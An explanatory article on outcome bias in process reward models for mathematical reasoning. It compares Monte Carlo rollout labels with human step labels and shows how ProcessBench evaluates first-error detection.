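# Outcome bias in process reward models trained on Monte Carlo step labels

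## Scoring steps, scoring answers, and the test of finding the first error

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem that another language model has solved. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or as a reward in further training. Human experts can label the steps a PRM learns from, but their time is expensive, so many developers compute the labels from final answers instead. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label records how many of these continuations, called rollouts, reach the known answer. The label therefore measures the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. A PRM has outcome bias to the extent that its step scores reflect the likelihood of a right final answer instead of the correctness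 of the step.

The difference already appears in very simple cases. Suppose the problem asks for the area, in square centimetres, of a square with sides of 4 cm, and a model writes the following (invented) solution:

1. All four sides of the square are 4 cm long.
2. The area of a square is the sum of its four sides.
3. 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, so the area is 16.

The answer is correct, because 4 × 4 is also 16. Step 2 is false, because the sum of the sides is the perimeter, not the area. In a square with sides of 5 cm, the sides add up to 20 cm but the area is 25 cm². A teacher would mark step 2 as wrong despite the correct answer, and a PRM should give it a low score for the same reason. A score based on the likely outcome would be high, because a continuation from step 2 reaches 16 whether it applies the false rule or multiplies the sides.

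### Reward models for answers and for steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right. For the solution above, the ORM's training label would be "correct". If a PRM's labels followed step correctness, they would be "correct" for step 1 and "wrong" for step 2.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Both of their reward models made a prediction after every step, but they were trained on different labels. The ORM's label for every step was whether the solution's final answer matched the reference, while the PRM's label was whether the steps so far were correct. Uesato and colleagues point out that choosing steps by their ORM score therefore means choosing the steps with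 the highest estimated probability of eventually reaching the right answer. A PRM trained on rollout labels learns to predict much the same thing.

The choice of label made little visible difference on these problems. When each reward model helped to select one of 96 sampled solutions, the final answer was wrong in 14.8% of cases with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Among selected solutions with a right answer, human annotators found a reasoning error in 4.4% of those chosen with the ORM and 3.5% of those chosen with the PRM, a gap well within the disagreement between annotators. The ORM's predictions even agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, although Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to the dataset. The comparison also did not fully separate the two kinds of label, because the researchers had so few step labels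 that they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters.

### Human step labels and their cost

To get those step labels, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a "major mistake". Under their instructions, a step counts as a major mistake if it states something incorrect, or if it has to be undone to reach the correct solution. All steps before the major mistake received the label "correct", and that step and everything after it received "incorrect". Cleaning removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

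Half of that definition concerns where a step leads, so even human annotators partly considered this. But under the definition, where a step leads can only count against it. A rollout label can also mark a step containing a false statement as correct because the right answer is still within reach.

Lightman and colleagues collected human labels on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels for the steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. On these harder problems, they found that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems. PRM800K has since been the usual example of what human step labels can do, and several comparisons between human and automatic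 labels use it.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes human annotation as prohibitively expensive and gives this as the reason researchers turned to automatic methods. Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset from 2023, estimates the quality of a step from the answers that sampled continuations reach, and OmegaPRM (2024) extends the idea with tree search. With a known final answer and enough computing power, such methods can label as many solutions as a developer wants. Zhang and colleagues, who work in Alibaba's Qwen team, trained on about 445,000 samples from Math-Shepherd, on 860,000 of their own and later on 3 million. The human-labelled PRM800K gave them roughly 265,000 after they removed overlaps with their test set. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on verifying proofs written in ordinary language, still describes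 step labels as coming mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

### Why the test concerns only the first error

For some time, researchers had no good way to tell how much accuracy they lost by using the cheaper Monte Carlo labels. They mostly evaluated PRMs with Best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The usual measure is how often the kept solution has the right final answer, so a PRM can do well while giving high scores to wrong steps.

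A direct test needs solutions in which somebody has marked the errors. Whether a step is correct is reasonably clear up to the first error, but after that the question may have no settled answer. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 where x should be 3. The later steps may follow every rule of algebra but still use the wrong value. Step 3 of the square example has the same problem. Its addition is correct, but the sum has nothing to do with the area, so two careful annotators could label the step differently without either being wrong.

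Developers follow different conventions for the steps after a solution's first error. Uesato and colleagues labelled all of them incorrect, whereas Zhang and colleagues deleted them from their training data. A test that scored every step would therefore partly measure which convention a model had learned. First-error detection avoids this because the model only has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

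### How ProcessBench was built

ProcessBench, which the Qwen team released in December 2024, is a benchmark for this task. (Zheng led the benchmark paper and Zhang led the later Qwen study, and the two papers share most of their authors.) Twelve open-source models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from four public datasets of rising difficulty. Because some models split their work into many short fragments and others wrote long blocks, Zheng and colleagues had another language model redraw the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph contained one logical step.

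The annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had passed a qualifying examination. Their instructions covered wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications, but the annotators did not have to name the type of error. Many of the problems were hard even for them, and they hesitated when unsure how to solve one. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check every step.

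Three experts examined each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth joined and then a fifth, until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, and the process as a whole discarded about 30% of the solutions. They also removed the fewer than 1% of solutions in which the final answer was wrong but the experts had found no error.

| Source | Level | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error | Share of flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
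|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 | 66.7% |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 47.8% |

Half of the solutions from each source have a correct final answer. Solutions with errors still outnumber those without, because the experts also found errors in some solutions with correct answers, more often on harder problems.

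The last column indicates how difficult the task is for people. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed at once on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Discarding solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also biases the test towards errors whose position is fairly clear. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the mix of problems, and that some labels on the Olympiad-level problems may still be wrong. The experts also had the reference solution, while the models under test receive only the problem and the solution to be checked.

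### From step scores to a predicted position

Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs alongside prompted critics, which are general language models asked in a prompt to find the first error, with no training for that task. A critic reads the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, writes out its analysis, and ends with the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds no error. Some of the critics were reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

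A PRM scores each step, so the evaluator has to convert the scores into a predicted position for the first error. The evaluator sets a threshold and predicts the earliest step that scores below it. If no step does, the prediction is "no error". Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a PRM gives the three steps of the square example scores of 0.98, 0.35 and 0.60. The prediction is step 2, which is correct. With scores of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.95, the prediction would be "no error", and the case would count as a miss. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would correct this prediction, but it would also reject sound steps in other solutions if they scored below 0.9. A prediction counts as correct only if it gives the exact position, so a PRM that gives the true error its lowest score still fails the case if an earlier, sound step also falls below the threshold.

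Most of the PRMs in the original evaluation classified each step as correct or incorrect, so they had no threshold to tune. Two Skywork PRMs instead gave continuous scores, and Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K portion and applied it to all four sources. An unsuitable threshold could explain a poor result on the harder problems, so they also tried the best threshold for each source. For the larger Skywork model, this raised the result on OlympiadBench from 22.9 to 27.1 and on Omni-MATH from 21.0 to 23.1. These gains were small, so most of the weakness on hard problems came from the scores themselves.

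These results are F1 scores. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions) × (accuracy on sound solutions) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot score well by accepting everything or by finding fault with everything. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained one of their PRMs by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Math-Shepherd data. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 4.0% of the flawed solutions (about 30 of 759) and correctly passed 95.0% of the sound ones. Its F1 is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 ÷ 99.0, or about 7.7, whereas an ordinary average would be 49.5. The overall ProcessBench score is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four sources, so the 400 grade-school solutions carry as much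 weight as the 1,000 from each of the harder datasets.

On that overall figure, the PRMs known to be trained only on rollout labels score between 26.6 and 40.2 in the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues. (The larger Skywork model scores 42.1, but the paper does not state where its labels came from.) The team trained two further PRMs only on solutions where the rollout labels and a language model judge agreed on the position of the error, and these score 73.5 and 78.3. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025 that were given only a prompt. Both are larger than the PRMs trained only on rollout labels, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Size aside, the result is odd because, according to Feng and colleagues, the two models learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problem-solving,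 without supervision of individual steps.

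## How rollout labels are made and what they measure

In that comparison, the PRMs trained only on rollout labels used the same basic labeling procedure. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated that potential from rollouts. They acknowledged that this definition introduces some noise but found the labels good enough to train a useful PRM.

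### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The procedure needs a problem with a known final answer, a solution written by a language model, and a completer, which is the language model that writes the rollouts. It works as follows:

1. Split the solution into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. Give the completer the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and sample K independent continuations, each ending in a final answer.
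3. Compare the K answers with the known answer and count the matches.
4. Convert the count into a label for the step.
5. Do the same for every other step.

If c of the K rollouts from a step reach the known answer, the two kinds of label are:

hard label: y = 1 if c ≥ 1, and y = 0 if c = 0

soft label: y = c ÷ K

With three successes in eight rollouts, the hard label is 1 ("correct") and the soft label is 0.375.

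One argument for the hard label is that valid reasoning from a false statement should not normally reach the right answer, so a single success suggests that nothing has gone wrong yet. This argument fails if the completer corrects the mistake, does not use the faulty step, or makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

For their main dataset, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH from each of two models. After they removed duplicates, about 170,000 solutions remained for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used Llemma-7B, an open-source mathematics model, as the completer and ran eight rollouts from each step (K = 8), so a ten-step solution required 80.

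The last stage is to train the PRM. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and at the end of each step it produces a score p between 0 and 1. With hard labels, the usual training loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the steps:

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The loss is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues chose two tokens from the model's vocabulary to stand for "has potential" and "no potential", and trained the model to predict one of them after each step. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the model's output layer with a small network that produces a single number. They used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft labels:

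L = Σ (p − y)²

Cross-entropy also works with fractional labels, and some developers use it for both kinds.

### Finding the first failing step with fewer rollouts

Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute, and much of it is unnecessary if the PRM only needs labels up to the first error. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, therefore replaced the step-by-step pass with a binary search. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts with rollouts from the middle of the solution. If at least one succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half for the error; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the remaining part until only one step is left.

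In an example from Luo and colleagues' paper, a quarter of the rollouts after step 4 succeed, half of those after step 6 succeed, and none of those after step 7 do, so a binary search places the first error at step 7 after three rounds. With K rollouts per check, the number of rollouts needed for a solution with M steps grows with K log M, rather than the K × M needed to label every step. Luo and colleagues aimed to cut each solution into 16 pieces and sampled eight rollouts per check. A binary search then takes four rounds and 32 rollouts, while labelling every piece takes 128 rollouts.

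OmegaPRM also saves the rollouts. Each one is a complete solution in its own right, so the method can search it for an error without repeating the work on the steps it shares with earlier solutions. The result is a tree of partial solutions. To choose which rollout to search next, the method combines a term that favours less-visited parts of the tree with this score:

Q = α^(1 − m) × β^(length ÷ L)

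Here m is the fraction of rollouts from the same starting point that succeeded, and α, β and L are constants (0.5, 0.9 and 500 tokens). The score is highest for short rollouts from points where nearly all attempts succeeded. Luo and colleagues wanted the ones that still ended in a wrong answer, because they expected these to contain mistakes the model should have avoided. With the same amount of computation, the step-by-step method produced 200,000 labelled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. The binary search accounts for only part of this 75-fold gain, and the rest comes from reusing rollouts.

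The search assumes, as Luo and colleagues state, that the rollouts give no false positives or false negatives. If the real error is in step 3 but one of the eight rollouts from the midpoint recovers from it, the search moves to the second half and never returns to step 3. The step-by-step method would give step 3 its own rollouts, which might all fail. The search can also name a sound step as the error if a sound partial solution leads into a difficult calculation and all eight rollouts fail.

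To limit both mistakes, Luo and colleagues first had the model attempt each of the 12,000 training problems 32 times. They discarded the problems it never solved, because even sound steps would have no successful rollouts, and those it always solved, because it might reach the right answer despite a wrong step. This filter removes only the extremes, so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time still has about an 81% chance of staying in the dataset.

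### What the success fraction estimates

The value of a partial solution, V(s), is the probability that a given completer reaches the right final answer from s, the problem together with the steps written so far. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, explain how soft labels estimate this value. Each rollout succeeds with probability V(s), so the number of successes in K independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a weighted coin. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, which on average equals V(s).

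Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, but its rollout label also depends on the model that completes the solution. Suppose a model has to find the area of a square with sides of 5 cm and writes that the area is the sum of the four sides. One completer applies this rule in every rollout and gets 20, so the step's hard label is 0. A stronger completer ignores the rule in six of eight rollouts, multiplies 5 by 5 and gets 25. The hard label is then 1 and the soft label is 0.75, although the step is still false.

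Label quality depends on the completer's training as well as its strength. Wang and colleagues found that labels matched human judgement more closely when the completer was larger or had better training data. The match was much worse when the completer had not seen the test questions in training, so they concluded that completers should learn the questions beforehand. This may help with sound steps on hard problems, but a completer that has memorised an answer could produce it from almost any starting point, including a wrong step.

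Value also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is. The first step of an Olympiad solution might correctly restate the problem and still have a value close to zero, because the completer cannot finish the solution. A wrong step in an easy problem might have a high value because the completer can easily correct it.

Researchers disagree about whether a PRM should predict value. Zhang and colleagues distinguish PRMs, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success. They argue that training a PRM on rollout labels brings the principles of a value model into it. Sun and colleagues draw a similar line between "reward-based" and "value-based" process verifiers, but they choose to build value-based verifiers and count Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as work of that kind. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues,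 2026) goes further and defines the process reward itself as the probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer. Under that definition, a high score for a wrong but recoverable step is a mistake only if someone uses it to decide whether the step is correct, as in first-error detection.

### Sampling error and the wrong target

The word "bias" can cause confusion here because statisticians use it in a narrower sense. An estimate is statistically unbiased if it is right on average over many repetitions. Sun and colleagues show that the success fraction is unbiased for value, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a lower variance. They therefore attribute the error in the labels to variance, which is:

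variance of the soft label = V(1 − V) ÷ K

The typical error of a rollout label is the square root of its variance. For a step with a value of 0.5, it is about 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.06 with 64. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, point out that the estimate is least accurate for values near 0.5. They also note that K rollouts allow only K + 1 different labels, so eight rollouts allow only nine.

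None of this contradicts the claim that rollout labels have outcome bias, because that claim concerns a different target. If correctness is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a wrong one, the total error of a soft label has two parts:

label − correctness = (label − value) + (value − correctness)

More rollouts shrink the sampling error towards zero but don't change the gap between a step's value and its correctness. For a sound step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time, the typical sampling error with eight rollouts is about 0.08, while the gap is 0.95.

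Hard labels behave differently because they depend on whether there is any success at all. A step receives the hard label "correct" with probability:

1 − (1 − V)^K

Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers from it in 10% of rollouts. With K = 8 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the step is more likely than not to be labelled "correct". Now suppose a step is sound but belongs to a hard problem, and the completer succeeds from it only 5% of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, in which case the step is labelled "wrong".

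| Rollouts per step (K) | Chance that the wrong step gets "correct" | Chance that the sound step gets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 4% |

Raising K from 8 to 64 almost eliminates the error on the sound step but makes an error on the wrong step nearly certain. With enough rollouts, the hard label records only whether the completer can ever reach the answer. A language model that samples its words at random can occasionally reach the right answer from almost any step, so nearly every step would eventually count as correct. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when the accuracy of their hard labels fell beyond four rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

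Soft labels do not solve the problem in this example. They average 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the sound one regardless of the number of rollouts, so additional rollouts only make the wrong step more likely to get the higher label.

If training succeeds, a PRM learns to predict the expected label, because that score gives the lowest cross-entropy or squared error on average. With soft labels, the ideal score is therefore the step's value, V. With hard labels and K = 8, it is 1 − (1 − V)⁸, so a step with a value of one third would already score 0.96, and a step with a value of 0.9 would score almost 1. If both steps are sound, hard labels correctly treat them alike, while soft labels penalise the one on the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues object to soft labels because they give many completely correct steps a target below 1, which makes it harder for the model to separate right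 from wrong.

Experiments have not settled whether soft or hard labels are better. Luo and colleagues compared them on a small set of MATH test problems, where a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly and one trained on hard labels 63.3%. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference when they used the PRMs to choose among solutions. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference at first, but after they removed solutions on which the rollouts and a language model judge disagreed about the error, hard labels did much better. They think noise in the unfiltered labels had hidden the difference.

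### How many successes should count

One lucky rollout can make a wrong step look correct. Zhang and colleagues tested stricter labels on their 3 million training samples, with eight rollouts per step, by raising the share of rollouts that must succeed for a step to count as correct from 1/8 to 7/8. Performance on both Best-of-N and ProcessBench got worse as this threshold rose. They recommend labeling a step wrong only when none of its rollouts succeed.

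In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on problems that combine text and images. Their training data contained 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million labelled steps, or about 51 million continuations at 16 rollouts per step. They trained two models under several labelling rules and measured how well each classified steps in VisualProcessBench, a benchmark with human step labels. The scores below are F1 over individual steps, so they are not comparable with ProcessBench F1.

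| Labelling rule | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" if at least 1 of 16 succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| "Correct" if at least 2 of 16 succeed | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| "Correct" if at least 3 of 16 succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft label | 61.5 | 62.2 |

The loss from requiring a second success is small, especially for the Qwen model, but requiring a third lowers both models' scores by more than two points compared with the default.

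In the same paper, Li and colleagues argue that steps with very few successful rollouts are harmful as positive examples. They say these steps act like steps with reversed labels, because the few successes may be accidental, for instance when the completer corrected itself later. If that were true of most of these steps, relabeling them as "wrong" should have helped.

Li and colleagues call a step reliable if the completer's chance of success from it exceeds a cut-off, and they show that the fewer rollouts succeed, the more likely the step is to be unreliable. This result is sound as a claim about the chance of success, but it does not show that the step is wrong, because a correct step on a very hard problem is also unreliable under this definition.

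Their experiments with smaller training sets give the claim some support. One set contained the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates, and another favoured solutions with both correct and wrong steps. The two had similar shares of steps labelled wrong (12.6% and 11.0%), but the positive steps in the mixed set had more successful rollouts. The InternVL model scored 64.7 after training on the mixed set and 64.2 on the low-success set. The difference is modest, and even the low-success set did better than a random quarter of the data (63.4).

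The results are consistent with each other if steps with very few successes include both wrong steps that the completer can repair and sound steps that it struggles to finish. Li and colleagues suggest this mixture to explain why higher thresholds hurt. With eight rollouts, the invented wrong step produces exactly one success 38% of the time and the invented sound step 28% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence either way. Requiring two successes would reduce the chance that the wrong step is labeled "correct" from 57% to 19%, but raise the chance that the sound step is labeled "wrong" from 66% to 94%. The stricter rule produces more incorrect labels in total if there are more than about 1.4 such sound steps for every such wrong one.

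The scarcity of negative labels may make this worse. In the data that Li and colleagues used, only 3.6% of steps had no successful rollouts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 steps, 36 are labeled negative and another 20 have exactly one successful rollout. Half of those 20 are sound, and all other labels are correct. If the 20 are labeled positive, ten of the 964 positive labels are wrong, or about 1%. Relabeling them as negative adds ten real errors to the negatives but also ten sound steps, so about 18% of the negative labels are wrong. A model trained on the changed labels could easily become worse at recognizing errors.

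Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one labelled "wrong", so a false negative also removes all later steps from the training data. With a higher threshold, a difficult but sound step can be mistaken for the first error, and any real error that comes after it is deleted too.

Leaving out uncertain steps avoids the need to label them. Li and colleagues do something similar by keeping only whole solutions that contain both positive and negative steps and whose positive steps have reasonably high success rates. This is compatible with their finding that a stricter threshold hurts, because leaving out a solution adds no false negatives. The balance between repairable errors and difficult sound steps depends on the problems and the completer, so a threshold that works for one dataset may not suit another.

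## Where rollout labels and human judgement of a step disagree

A rollout label can mark a step as correct when a careful reader would mark it as wrong, or mark a sound step as wrong. Several research groups have compared rollout labels with human labels to find out how often this happens and why. Their comparisons cover the labels themselves rather than PRMs trained on them.

### Why wrong steps pass and sound steps fail

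The most obvious reason a wrong step passes is that the completer corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly divides out 3 and 7, then treats the remaining factor, 481, as prime. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A completer that starts after the false claim can still factor 481 and answer 40, and every rollout that does so counts in favour of the false claim.

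Other errors pass uncorrected because they don't change the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that computes x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question only asks for |x|. An invalid method can also produce the right number by coincidence, as in the square with sides of 4 cm, or when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Two errors can also cancel, as when one step mistakenly doubles a quantity and a later step mistakenly halves it.

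Mang and colleagues had four annotators examine right answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had reached through faulty reasoning on competition problems. They counted 131 instances. In the largest group, with 34, the model performed an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 39 involved either rules inferred from a few cases or convenient assumptions that happened to hold. Numerical coincidences accounted for 22, and errors with no effect on the answer for 15.

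The remaining 21 were what Mang and colleagues call "miracle steps", in which a confused solution suddenly states the correct result. They also had the model answer the same problems without any working. The right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers. Allowing 64 candidates makes this a lenient test, but hard labelling is also lenient, because a step is marked correct if just one rollout from it succeeds.

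A sound step can be labelled wrong simply because the completer cannot finish the problem. Xie and colleagues point out that this error is harder to correct afterwards than the one that arises when a completer repairs a flawed step. A repair is usually visible in the text of the rollout, whereas a failed rollout gives no such evidence about whether the earlier step was sound.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues that rollout labels are noisier when a model reviews and revises its own work, as reasoning models do, because later revisions correct more of the wrong steps.

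### Right answers with a wrong step inside

If a solution contains an error and still ends in the right answer, a wrong step has led to the known answer at least once. Zheng and colleagues report how common this is among the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench:

| Source | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
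| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of right-answer solutions that contained an error rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote the solutions, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others. Length explains little of the increase, although harder problems have longer solutions and so more steps that could be wrong. GSM8K solutions have about five steps on average, and flawed Omni-MATH solutions have between eight and nine. If the error rate per step were the same on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, only about 6% of right-answer Omni-MATH solutions would contain an error.

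A right answer is good evidence of sound steps on grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH slightly more than half of the solutions with right answers contain an error. Rollouts are also model-written solutions, and the labelling procedure checks only their final answers, so Zheng and colleagues warn that such errors could invalidate many of the labels on hard problems.

Difficulty also makes the labels less informative because the completer succeeds less often after sound steps. If the completer recovers from a wrong step in 5% of rollouts, then with eight rollouts that step has a 34% chance of the hard label "correct". On an easy problem, the completer might succeed in 90% of rollouts after a sound step, which would then almost always be labelled "correct". On a hard problem, it might succeed in only 10%, which lowers the sound step's chance of being labelled "correct" to 57% and makes the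 label much less useful for telling the two steps apart.

The ProcessBench shares depend partly on what counts as an error. The annotators also marked missing justifications and unwarranted assumptions, so some of the flawed solutions may contain gaps in the argument but no false statement. The solutions come from Qwen and Llama models released in 2024, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

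The closest newer measurement is in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a reasoning error. This is well below the Olympiad-level figures in ProcessBench, but Yeadon and colleagues also defined errors more narrowly and did not count a plausible claim as an error merely because the model had left out the proof. Their count is somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

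Other recent figures measure related things:

- Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which their small Qwen model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. On these, faulty reasoning lay behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The selection probably makes these rates higher than they would be on ordinary problems.
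- *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, reports that 66 of 996 right-answer solutions (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less. The score mainly reflects how many of the expected reasoning steps a solution covers, so a low score does not always mean an error.
- *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses an automatic check that finds arithmetic slips in between 0.6% and 14.3% of the right-answer solutions, depending on the model. The check cannot detect a misstated rule.

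Newer models still make errors in solutions that reach the right answer, although none of these studies repeats the ProcessBench measurement. The older figures may be more relevant to rollout labels, because developers need millions of rollouts and have often used small open models to produce them, such as Llemma-7B for Math-Shepherd.

### Where rollout labels place the first error

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used ProcessBench to measure how far rollout labels depart from experts' labels. Their four completers were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer produced eight rollouts per step, and they took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted location of the error. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning. They call the share of successful attempts the completer's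 self-confidence, although it measures how often the model solves the problem, not how sure it is.

Early predictions, in which the labels mark a sound step as wrong, came mostly from problems that the completer rarely solved. We would expect this if the completer could not finish those problems.

Late predictions, in which the labels mark the true error as correct, depended more on which model generated the completions. The stronger Qwen model's late predictions were concentrated on problems it usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its ability to correct errors. The Llama model's late predictions were spread more evenly.

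The labels can place an error too late even when the completer repairs it only some of the time. Suppose step 3 contains the first error and one of the eight rollouts from it corrects the mistake, so step 3 is labelled correct. Step 4 builds on the wrong result, which leaves the completer more to undo, and all eight rollouts fail. The labels then place the first error at step 4. Ding and colleagues found this pattern on problems that the completers solved well. When the labels placed an error at the wrong step, that step was usually close to the true position and more often late than early.

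Overall, the labels had a noise ratio of 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ding and colleagues count a solution as clean only if the predicted and true error positions match exactly, so more than half of the solutions were mislabelled. The measure is strict because a prediction that is one step late counts the same as a missed error. ProcessBench also consists mostly of competition and Olympiad problems, so a training set of easier problems would probably have less noise.

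People also find it difficult to locate the exact step where an error occurs. In a pilot study for their physics dataset, Yeadon and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. The ProcessBench labels are more reliable because the benchmark keeps only solutions on which three experts agreed.

Some errors barely change the rollout results. Ding and colleagues report that their method could not effectively handle solutions that contain an error but have every step labelled correct. They attribute this to the assumption that a right final answer implies correct intermediate steps. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions (just under a quarter) have a right final answer.

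### Agreement with human labels on individual steps

Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels for individual steps on a test subset of PRM800K. They generated hard labels with seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, of which four were mathematics models and three were general instruction-tuned models.

They also tested how much of the disagreement came from self-correction. They used a 14-billion-parameter language model to find later steps in successful rollouts that explicitly revised the step being labelled. When the model found one, they no longer counted the rollout as a success for that step. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the labels after this change. The F1 scores are again calculated over individual steps.

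| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy without self-corrected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 69.8 | 66.9% |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 65.0 | 70.6% |
| Math-7B | 64.6% | 67.4 | 68.4% |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 67.1 | 70.3% |
| General 7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 52.1 | 71.0% |
| General 14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 55.1 | 68.4% |
| General 32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 54.9 | 67.2% |

Rollout labels agreed with the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. The general models did worse than the mathematics models, and the gap was much larger in F1 than in accuracy. Even the 32-billion-parameter general model scored about 15 points lower in F1 than the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

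The last column suggests that self-correction is part of the reason. Discounting self-corrected successes raised label accuracy by 10 points for the general 7B model, but by only 1.4 points for the smallest mathematics model. No completer's labels exceeded 71% accuracy even then, so other factors cause much of the disagreement. The judging model may also have missed some corrections, and it cannot fix the labels of sound steps from which the completer fails to reach the correct answer.

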